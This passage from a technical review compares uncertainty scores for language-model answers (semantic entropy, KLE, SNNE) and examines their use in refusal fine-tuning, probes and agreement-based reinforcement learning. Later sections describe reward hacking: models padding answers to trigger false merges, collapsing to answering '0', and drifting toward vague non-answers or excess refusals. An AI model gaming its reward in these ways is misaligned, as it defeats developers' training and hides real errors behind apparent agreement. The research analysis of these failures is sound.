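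The answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The French capital is Paris" show how these scores soften a false split. Suppose the classifier treats the first two as fully equivalent, but between either of them and the third it gives an entailment probability of 0.95 in one direction and 0.45 in the other. The strict rule puts the third answer in its own cluster, while the average weight of the link is 0.70. The table compares this case with a perfect classifier and with a third answer of "Rome", for which both probabilities are 0.02 and both labels are contradiction. SNNE uses the average entailment probability as $f$ here, with $\tau = 1$. The scores have different scales, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

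| | All three recognised as equivalent | Near miss | Third answer is "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Graph measure | 1 | 1.16 | 1.95 |
| KLE | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| SNNE | −2.10 | −1.98 | −1.76 |

Semantic entropy gives the near miss the same score as a real disagreement. The graph measure puts it only about a sixth of the way from agreement to disagreement, and the other two scores put it a little over a third of the way.

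This works only if the classifier is unsure. If the classifier gave the paraphrase a probability of 0.02 in both directions, the graph measure would be 1.95, the same as for "Rome". The graph measure and KLE both take their input from an entailment model, so they can't correct its confident mistakes. KLE also counts two answers that are neutral to each other as half as similar as two equivalent ones, although "camel" and "scorpion" are different animals.

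SNNE doesn't need an entailment model, because its default similarity is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. This makes SNNE sensitive to wording. Three copies of "Paris" score −2.10 and the three paraphrases above score −1.76, so rewording the right answer raises the score by 0.34. Changing the last paraphrase to "The French capital is Rome" raises it by only another 0.09, to −1.67.

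### Head-to-head results

The table gives the average AUROC of each alternative and of semantic entropy in the same study. None of the alternatives is an LLM judge.

| Study | Alternative | Its AUROC | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SINdex* | Embedding clusters | 0.845 | 0.788 |
| *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | Embedding clusters | 0.791 | 0.786 |
| Tong and colleagues | Hybrid clusters | 0.773 | 0.705 |
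| Sankalpana and colleagues | KLE with embeddings | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| | KLE | 0.766 | 0.792 |
| *Beyond Semantic Entropy* | KLE | 0.785 | 0.795 |
| | Graph measure | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| | SNNE | 0.820 | 0.795 |

SNNE beat semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.04 for all six language models in its study. Its evaluation has a similar weakness to *SINdex*'s, because it counted an answer as correct if the answer shared enough words with the reference. The graph measure and KLE did slightly worse than semantic entropy. Sankalpana and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat KLE in 24 of 30 comparisons.

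*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* found almost the reverse. It compared eleven methods on answers from five language models, using the same DeBERTa classifier for every method that needed one. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers simulated 100 matches between each pair of methods. In each match, they drew an AUROC for each method from that method's range of uncertainty, and the method with the higher value won. They then used a chess-style rating system to rank the methods. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each method's rank.

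| Method | Rank |
|---|---|
| Graph measure | 1–3 |
| KLE | 1–3 |
| Estimated number of meanings, using the graph measure | 1–4 |
| Entropy over word sequences | 3–4 |
| Discrete semantic entropy, corrected for unseen meanings with the graph measure | 4–5 |
| SNNE | 6 |
| Standard semantic entropy, its discrete version and three other cluster-based scores | 7–11 |

A ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, so a method that always wins by 0.005 can come first. Still, it is striking that entropy over word sequences, which ignores meaning, ranked above standard semantic entropy. In the *Nature* paper it scored about 0.10 lower. Both studies used sentence-length answers, but the *Nature* paper compared them with GPT-3.5, and this ranking used a small version of DeBERTa that wasn't given the question. The reversal may mean that sentence-length answers need a better judge, although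 the language models and datasets also differed.

Answer length might explain why graded scores did so well in this ranking and not in the other studies. When answers are a few words long, many are exact copies and few are partial matches, which are where a graded score helps. Full sentences leave more room for partial matches. Results from *Beyond Semantic Entropy* for Phi-3-mini, a small language model, partly support this. The paper measures how well each method identifies poor outputs, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On summaries, KLE scored 0.56 and discrete semantic entropy 0.37. On translations, which are also full sentences, KLE led by only 0.71 to 0.70.

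### Better judgement or more information?

A method can improve on semantic entropy by judging meaning more accurately or by keeping more of the judge's output. Most of the papers change both, or change one in a way that affects the other.

The ranking of eleven methods is good evidence that keeping more information helps, at least for sentences. The graph measure, KLE and semantic entropy all used the same classifier, so their different ranks must come from how they used its output. KLE uses only the classifier's labels, not its probabilities, so its advantage must come from using the labels for all the pairs, counting one-way entailment as partial agreement, and distinguishing neutral from contradiction.

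Nguyen and colleagues also tested SNNE with the DeBERTa model that did the clustering for semantic entropy, so the two effects can be separated for longer outputs. The table uses the same 0-to-1 measure as above, with outputs graded either by shared words (ROUGE-L) or by the similarity of their words' embeddings (BERTScore).

| Task and grading | Discrete semantic entropy | SNNE with DeBERTa | SNNE with word overlap |
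|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Summaries, BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Translations, ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Translations, BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Dropping the clusters while keeping DeBERTa accounts for at least half of the improvement in every row, and about three quarters of the largest improvement. The rest comes from replacing DeBERTa with word overlap. Word overlap may help because the grading also gives higher scores to outputs worded like the reference. It is unlikely to be a better judge of meaning, since it can't recognise a paraphrase that uses different words.

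For short answers, the cleanest attempt to change only the judgement is the one by Sankalpana and colleagues. They kept KLE's entropy calculation and replaced its entailment weights with

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of two answers. Average AUROC rose from 0.766 to 0.793. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose $\sigma$ by its AUROC on the same datasets. They also kept $t = 0.3$, although their weights only go up to 1 and KLE's can reach 2, so heat spreads through the two networks at different speeds.

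The best $\sigma$ also casts doubt on whether the embeddings judged meaning better. It was 0.1 for all six language models, the smallest value the researchers tried. If the embeddings have length 1, as is usual, this setting gives two answers a weight of only 0.007 when their cosine similarity is 0.95, and 0.37 when it is 0.99. The method therefore counts little besides near-copies as agreement, and it may be detecting how often the model repeats itself word for word. Running exact string matching through the same entropy calculation would show how much the embeddings add.

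## Can entailment-based scores safely select or reward training data?

When a detector wrongly flags an answer, the user loses one answer, and rerunning the detector with a better entailment model can correct the mistake. The same mistake is harder to undo in training. If the score determines the training targets, a clustering mistake becomes a wrong label, which may also affect the model's answers to questions that were never clustered. If the score is a reward, the model also changes its answers in response to it, and may drift towards the kinds of answers that the entailment model misjudges.

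### Teaching a model when to refuse

Uncertainty scores can be used in training to teach a model to admit ignorance. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. They fine-tuned the model on the reference answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the resulting models were better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

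A variant called R-Tuning-U decides which questions are uncertain without using the reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question, computes the entropy over the distinct answers, and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. This works for multiple-choice questions, where the same answer is always the same letter, but with free text every rewording counts as a different answer.

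Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used semantic entropy to solve that problem. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets (TriviaQA, BioASQ, Natural Questions and SQuAD), without the source passages:

1. As in the *Nature* paper, the model gives one standard answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1.
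2. The program computes discrete semantic entropy from the ten answers, using the strict two-way test.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the training label is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the label is the model's own standard answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these labels.

They repeated the training with nine thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.25, and kept the one that worked best on 500 validation questions. They ran this procedure with each of two entailment models, DeBERTa and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The larger model, Llama, acted as an LLM judge, with five worked examples in its prompt.

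Below the threshold, the model learns to repeat its usual answer whether or not that answer is correct, so the method trains the model on its consistent errors even when the clusters are perfect. R-Tuning avoids this by checking the answers against a reference.

### How clustering mistakes become wrong labels

Suppose a language model knows the answer and all ten samples mean the same thing, so it should learn to answer. If the entailment model wrongly puts one sample in its own cluster, the entropy rises to 0.325. With a threshold of 0.25, the language model would then be trained to refuse. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still be trained to answer after one such error but not after two, because clusters of eight, one and one have an entropy of 0.639.

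This pattern continues through all nine thresholds. Each step of 0.25 takes exactly one more stray answer to cause a wrong refusal, until at 2.25 all ten answers have to be in separate clusters. But a higher threshold also accepts more real disagreement:

| Threshold | Stray answers needed for a wrong refusal | Real two-way disagreements that still count as certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | None |
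| 0.50 | 2 | 9–1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | All of them, including 5–5 |

False merges cause the opposite mistake. If seven samples give one answer and three give another, the entropy is 0.611, and at a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5 the model being trained should learn to refuse. If the entailment model merges the two groups, the entropy falls to 0 and the model being trained learns to give an answer it was unsure of. At a threshold of 0.75 or above, the merge makes no difference because 0.611 is already low enough for the answer to be accepted.

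Low thresholds can produce many wrong refusals even with a fairly accurate classifier. With the 95% recognition rate and independent errors assumed earlier, a threshold of 0.25 would give the refusal label to about 370 of every 1,000 questions whose ten answers all mean the same thing. A threshold of 0.5 would give it to about 70. Repeated wording would lower both numbers.

R-Tuning-U instead marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. If false splits raised every question's entropy by a similar amount, the ranking and the labels would stay the same. However, a model that knew 80% of the answers would still learn to express doubt about half the questions.

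Random label errors may partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but consistent errors don't. Earlier sections described several kinds of equivalent answers that entailment models tend to treat as different, such as the same date written in two formats. If these errors pushed many date questions over the threshold, the model being trained could learn to treat date questions as ones it can't answer.

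### The same training with two entailment models

Tjandra and colleagues score the trained models by their accuracy–engagement distance (AED). If a model answers $C$ of $D$ questions correctly and $I$ incorrectly, and refuses the rest,

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}.$$

A lower AED is better. A model that gets everything right scores 0, one that gets everything wrong scores 1, and one that refuses every question scores 0.71. If a model never refuses, its AED is its error rate. If that model then starts refusing a set of questions, its score improves only if it would have got more than half of them wrong.

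The table shows the average AED. "Same dataset" means the training and test questions came from the same source. The "long" answers were single sentences, so the experiment doesn't cover paragraph-length answers.

| | Untrained model | R-Tuning (correctness) | R-Tuning-U (exact wording) | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa | Semantic entropy, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
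| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 |
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Sentences, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 |

The last two columns differ only in the entailment model and the threshold chosen for it, so comparing them is the most direct test of whether the choice of entailment model matters for training. For short answers, the choice made almost no difference, and both trained versions improved on the untrained model. For sentences, the trained model was slightly better than the untrained one with Llama-3-70B as the entailment model, but worse with DeBERTa.

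R-Tuning-U, which cannot recognise paraphrases, did worst on sentences. Ten differently worded sentences have an entropy of 2.30, which is above every threshold in the sweep, so R-Tuning-U probably taught the model to refuse far too often. Results on sentences improved when DeBERTa replaced exact wording, and again when Llama-3-70B replaced DeBERTa. This pattern is consistent with false splits causing the problem, although nobody counted them in this experiment.

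In the tests on the same dataset, about 80% of DeBERTa's disadvantage came from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and from a mixed training set that included it. On BioASQ sentences, the AED was 0.438 with DeBERTa, 0.353 with Llama-3-70B and 0.354 without training. If the untrained model answered everything, it got about 65% right. If the model trained with DeBERTa's labels gave no more wrong answers than the untrained model, an AED of 0.438 means it got at most about 49% right, so it must have refused many questions that it could answer.

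Medical vocabulary alone doesn't explain this, because with short answers the two entailment models did about equally well on BioASQ (0.395 and 0.397). The harm also spread beyond the questions that DeBERTa had clustered. A model trained on sentence answers to the Google searches in Natural Questions scored 0.404 on BioASQ with DeBERTa's labels and 0.318 with Llama's. On TriviaQA, models trained on other datasets did slightly better with DeBERTa's labels than with Llama's, though both versions were worse than no training.

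The gains from the better judge are also modest. Tjandra and colleagues describe a 30.1% reduction in hallucination rates, but that figure is the fall in AED from R-Tuning-U's 0.521 to 0.364. Compared with the untrained model, AED falls by about 4% for sentences and 8% for short answers. The same-dataset results also come from the questions used to choose the threshold, which favours the methods that have one. The results on new datasets avoid this problem and support the same conclusion about sentences.

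Across all nine thresholds, the models trained with Llama-3-70B's labels gave the best trade-off between right and wrong answers for sentences on new datasets. For short answers, no method was consistently ahead. The threshold sweep makes it unlikely that a badly chosen threshold caused DeBERTa's poor results, but one 8-billion-parameter model and a light form of fine-tuning are a narrow basis for a general rule.

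### Training a probe on the scores

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because it needs about ten extra answers to every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a substitute that needs much less. It is a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network while it processes a text. Their probe uses logistic regression to predict from the hidden state of one answer whether semantic entropy would be high or low.

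The training labels mark whether a discrete semantic entropy score, computed from ten samples, falls above or below a cut-off. The cut-off splits the scores into two groups so that each score is as close as possible to its own group's average. DeBERTa clustered the short answers, and GPT-3.5 clustered the sentences.

Turning the score into two classes removes some small errors. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, average entropy was 1.84 without the source passage and 0.50 with it. If the cut-off is between such values, a single stray answer doesn't change the label, but a split into several large clusters still would.

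The probes predicted the high and low labels with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Kossen and colleagues then compared them with probes trained directly on correctness to see which better detected wrong answers. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar datasets. On unfamiliar ones, the entropy probes had AUROCs 2 to 11 points higher on average, depending on the model, but they still didn't match semantic entropy computed from samples.

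These results suggest that the labels carry information about uncertainty, since a probe that had learned only DeBERTa's mistakes would be unlikely to detect errors on new datasets. Another test supports this: giving Llama-2-7B the source passage raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered the probe's predictions of high entropy, although the probe had not been trained on such inputs.

But predicting the labels well doesn't show that the labels are right. On BioASQ, the probes for Llama-2-7B did very well even when they used the model's early layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probes were detecting yes–no questions, which usually have low entropy because they have few possible answers. A probe could learn a clustering mistake in the same way. If DeBERTa regularly split correct answers to questions about dates into separate clusters, the probe could learn to predict high entropy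 for any question that asks for a date, and its AUROC against DeBERTa's labels would go up.

The mistake would then be harder to find, because the probe produces no clusters to inspect. Researchers could measure how much of the probe's behaviour came from DeBERTa by relabelling the same sampled answers with another entailment model and training a second probe on those labels.

### Rewarding answers that agree

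Reinforcement learning rewards each of a model's answers and makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For maths problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which requires reference answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding agreement between answers instead of correctness. Its method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), samples several answers, clusters them by meaning, and rewards each answer with its cluster's share of the sample. If seven of twelve answers mean the same thing, each of the seven gets 7/12.

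The program then compares each reward with the average for that question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The model therefore gives its most common answers more often, and semantic entropy falls.

EMPO compares only the final answers, which the model puts in a box, rather than whole solutions. For maths, fixed rules determine whether two expressions are equal. For general questions in subjects such as physics and economics, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to check answers checks whether two answers are equivalent. The paper describes this as a two-way test, but the published code runs the check only once per pair, presenting one answer as the reference and the other as a student's answer.

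The gains were large:

| Model and test | Before training | EMPO | Training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five maths tests | 28.1% | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests | 30.7% | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

Much of the improvement on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, seems to come from learning how to take the test. With five worked examples in the prompt and no EMPO training, the 7B model scored 46.8%, most of the way to the 50.1% it reached after EMPO. A 3B model scored higher with worked examples (35.3%) than after EMPO (34.1%).

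Zhang, Wu and colleagues also found that the untrained maths model caught up with the trained one when allowed many attempts at each problem. They conclude that training mainly helps the model choose good reasoning it could already produce. An agreement reward can do this when the model's most common answer is usually right and the clusters are good enough to identify that answer.

Their first attempt on the general questions used DeBERTa for clustering. According to an appendix, the clusters were poor and training "suffered from frequent reward hacking", meaning that the model earned rewards without getting better at the task. Switching to the 1.5-billion-parameter checker let them extend the method to these questions. This is direct evidence that the choice of entailment model can determine whether such training works. But the appendix gives no error rates or examples, so we don't know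 what the model learned to do.

### How a model could exploit false merges

One plausible route starts with the overlap shortcut. Suppose that a model sometimes pads its answer with a long restatement of the question, and that the entailment model then sees so much shared text that it overlooks the part that differs. Take ten answers to a question about a year of birth:

| Answers | Reward with correct clusters | Reward if the padded answers merge |
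|---|---|---|
| Three say "1912" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two say "1921" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Five padded answers give five other years | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the ten rewards | 0.18 | 0.38 |

With correct clusters, the padded answers receive less reward than average and become rarer. With the false merge, they receive the most reward, even though no two of them agree, and training makes padding more common. This can happen even if the model being trained has no information about the entailment model.

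Eventually all ten answers might be padded and form one cluster. Each would then earn the maximum reward of 1, and semantic entropy would be 0. Because every reward would equal the average, training on this question would not push the model to change back. The training curves would show perfect agreement even though the years in the answers still differed.

If the entailment model mistakenly merges all the answers to a question, the formula makes the error harmless, because every answer gets the same reward and the model being trained learns nothing from that question. Mistakenly merging only some of the answers is dangerous because it favours some answers over others.

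False splits also create an incentive, though probably a milder one. If the program separates ten equivalent answers into six with one phrasing and four with another, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Training then favours the more common phrasing, so the model's wording becomes more uniform, but this wouldn't make its answers less accurate.

Vague answers could earn high rewards even when the clustering is correct. Ten sampled answers to a hard question might include six different specific answers and four statements that the matter is disputed. Those four mean the same thing, so each earns 0.4, while each specific answer earns 0.1. Rewarding agreement could make refusals more common in the same way.

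This account of padding and vagueness is conjecture. It fits the reward hacking that Zhang, Wu and colleagues saw with DeBERTa, but so do other explanations. Reading the clusters at several points during training would show whether it is correct, because merges of conflicting answers would become more common if the model were exploiting them.

### Collapse with correct clusters

Rewards for agreement can also fail when answers are compared by exact match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward, which is 1 if an answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. By step 846, the model answered "0" to unrelated problems and received the full reward. In one case, the model correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but still gave 0 as its final answer. *Co-rewarding*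 (2025) reports the same behavior.

No entailment model could have prevented this, because the answers were the same. The reward measures agreement between answers to one question, so a model that always outputs "0" gets a perfect score.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five rewards that a model can compute without reference answers, including majority voting. With each reward, accuracy first rose and then fell, and changing the training settings only affected when it fell. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. EMPO wasn't one of the five, and its published training curves show accuracy still rising, so we can't tell from them whether it would also collapse with longer training.

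The paper's explanation is that such rewards strengthen whatever answer the model already prefers. When He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 25 maths problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, it only became more confident. The 2025 paper *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that majority voting has the same tendency, with the probability of the most likely answer approaching 1 even if that answer is wrong.

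Wrong majorities aren't always harmful, though. In another experiment, He, Zuo and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both problems had already improved when the model trained on them directly. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why majority-vote training can resemble training on correct answers. One question is whether the errors in the reward have something in common across a batch of problems, since they may largely cancel if they don't.

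A theory by Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how a shared error can take over. Ding cites experiments in which majority-vote training was stable on up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. In the theory, each problem has some parameters of its own and shares others with every problem. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameters receive only $1/N$ of the training signal, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. The shared parameters receive the signal from all the problems, so a common tendency, such as a preference for a particular number, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. More problems give it more time to grow before the individual answers are settled. Collapse occurs above roughly

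$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems. Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random push towards a common answer, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem. $G$ measures how much room the push has to grow, and it is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter.

Ding tested the idea in a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. The theory was less accurate at predicting which runs would fail, and it underestimated the failure rate.

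A style that fools the entailment model on every question would be a shared tendency of this kind. If the theory applies here, adding more training questions would make the trained model more likely to learn that style. Ding models majority votes on exact final answers, so the theory is untested for clustering mistakes.

### Which safeguards address which failure

Several methods guard against false consensus. EMPO skips questions whose semantic entropy is very high, because the model's most common answer is then unreliable, and questions whose entropy is very low, because more training could make the model overconfident. *Co-rewarding* uses agreement across rephrased versions of a question, and *Dual Consensus* (2026) replaces the single majority vote with a two-stage one. These methods make it harder for one wrong answer to dominate. But if the same entailment model compares the answers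 at every stage, a style that causes an error at one stage can cause it again at another. EMPO's filter also relies on the clusters, so wrongly merging answers that disagree can lower a question's entropy enough to remove it from training.

Early stopping limits the damage from either failure. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a self-consistency reward helped at first and then led to reward hacking, and it proposes early stopping and introducing problems in a planned order. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) saw every method collapse eventually, although their rewards used token entropy and answer length instead of clusters. They stopped each run when accuracy on validation questions peaked. Llama-3.1-8B got worse from the start with every reward they tried, so early stopping could not help that model.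 Early stopping also still requires some questions with reference answers.

Where an outside check exists, it is safer than agreement among a model's answers. He, Zuo and colleagues recommend basing rewards on checks such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, which a model can't pass just by repeating itself. Many questions have no such check, and semantic clustering is most useful for those questions.

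Researchers could use a second judge to catch the entailment model's mistakes. For refusal training, they could cluster the same samples with both models and leave out any question the two label differently. In the earlier example, a single judge wrongly assigned refusals to about 370 of 1,000 known questions at a threshold of 0.25. If two equally accurate judges made independent mistakes, both would wrongly assign refusals to about 140 of those questions. If they shared weaknesses, the number would stay close to 370, so a second classifier trained on MNLI would be a poor choice.

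For reinforcement learning, the second judge should not be used to compute the training reward. Researchers could use it to recluster a sample of answers every few hundred steps, then compare the rewards from those clusters with the ones used in training. If the training reward kept rising while the second judge's reward levelled off, the model would probably be exploiting the first judge. A person should also read some of the largest clusters at each check, because both judges might make the same wrong merge. Neither step would catch a model that answers "0" to everything, so the check needs to include questions with known answers.

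Shorter inputs also help. EMPO's boxed answers leave much less room for padding than full solutions, and Tjandra and colleagues found little difference between DeBERTa and a much larger judge on short answers. But their result comes from training on fixed labels. In reinforcement learning, answers change as the model trains, so a classifier that handles the model's first answers well may do worse on later ones.

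Some uses of the score give clustering mistakes less influence over what the model learns. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, computed semantic entropy once, before training, to order maths problems from easy to hard. They grouped solutions by final answer and used reference answers to determine rewards during training. In this kind of scheme, a false split moves a problem to a later stage of training, but the model is still rewarded only for solving it correctly.
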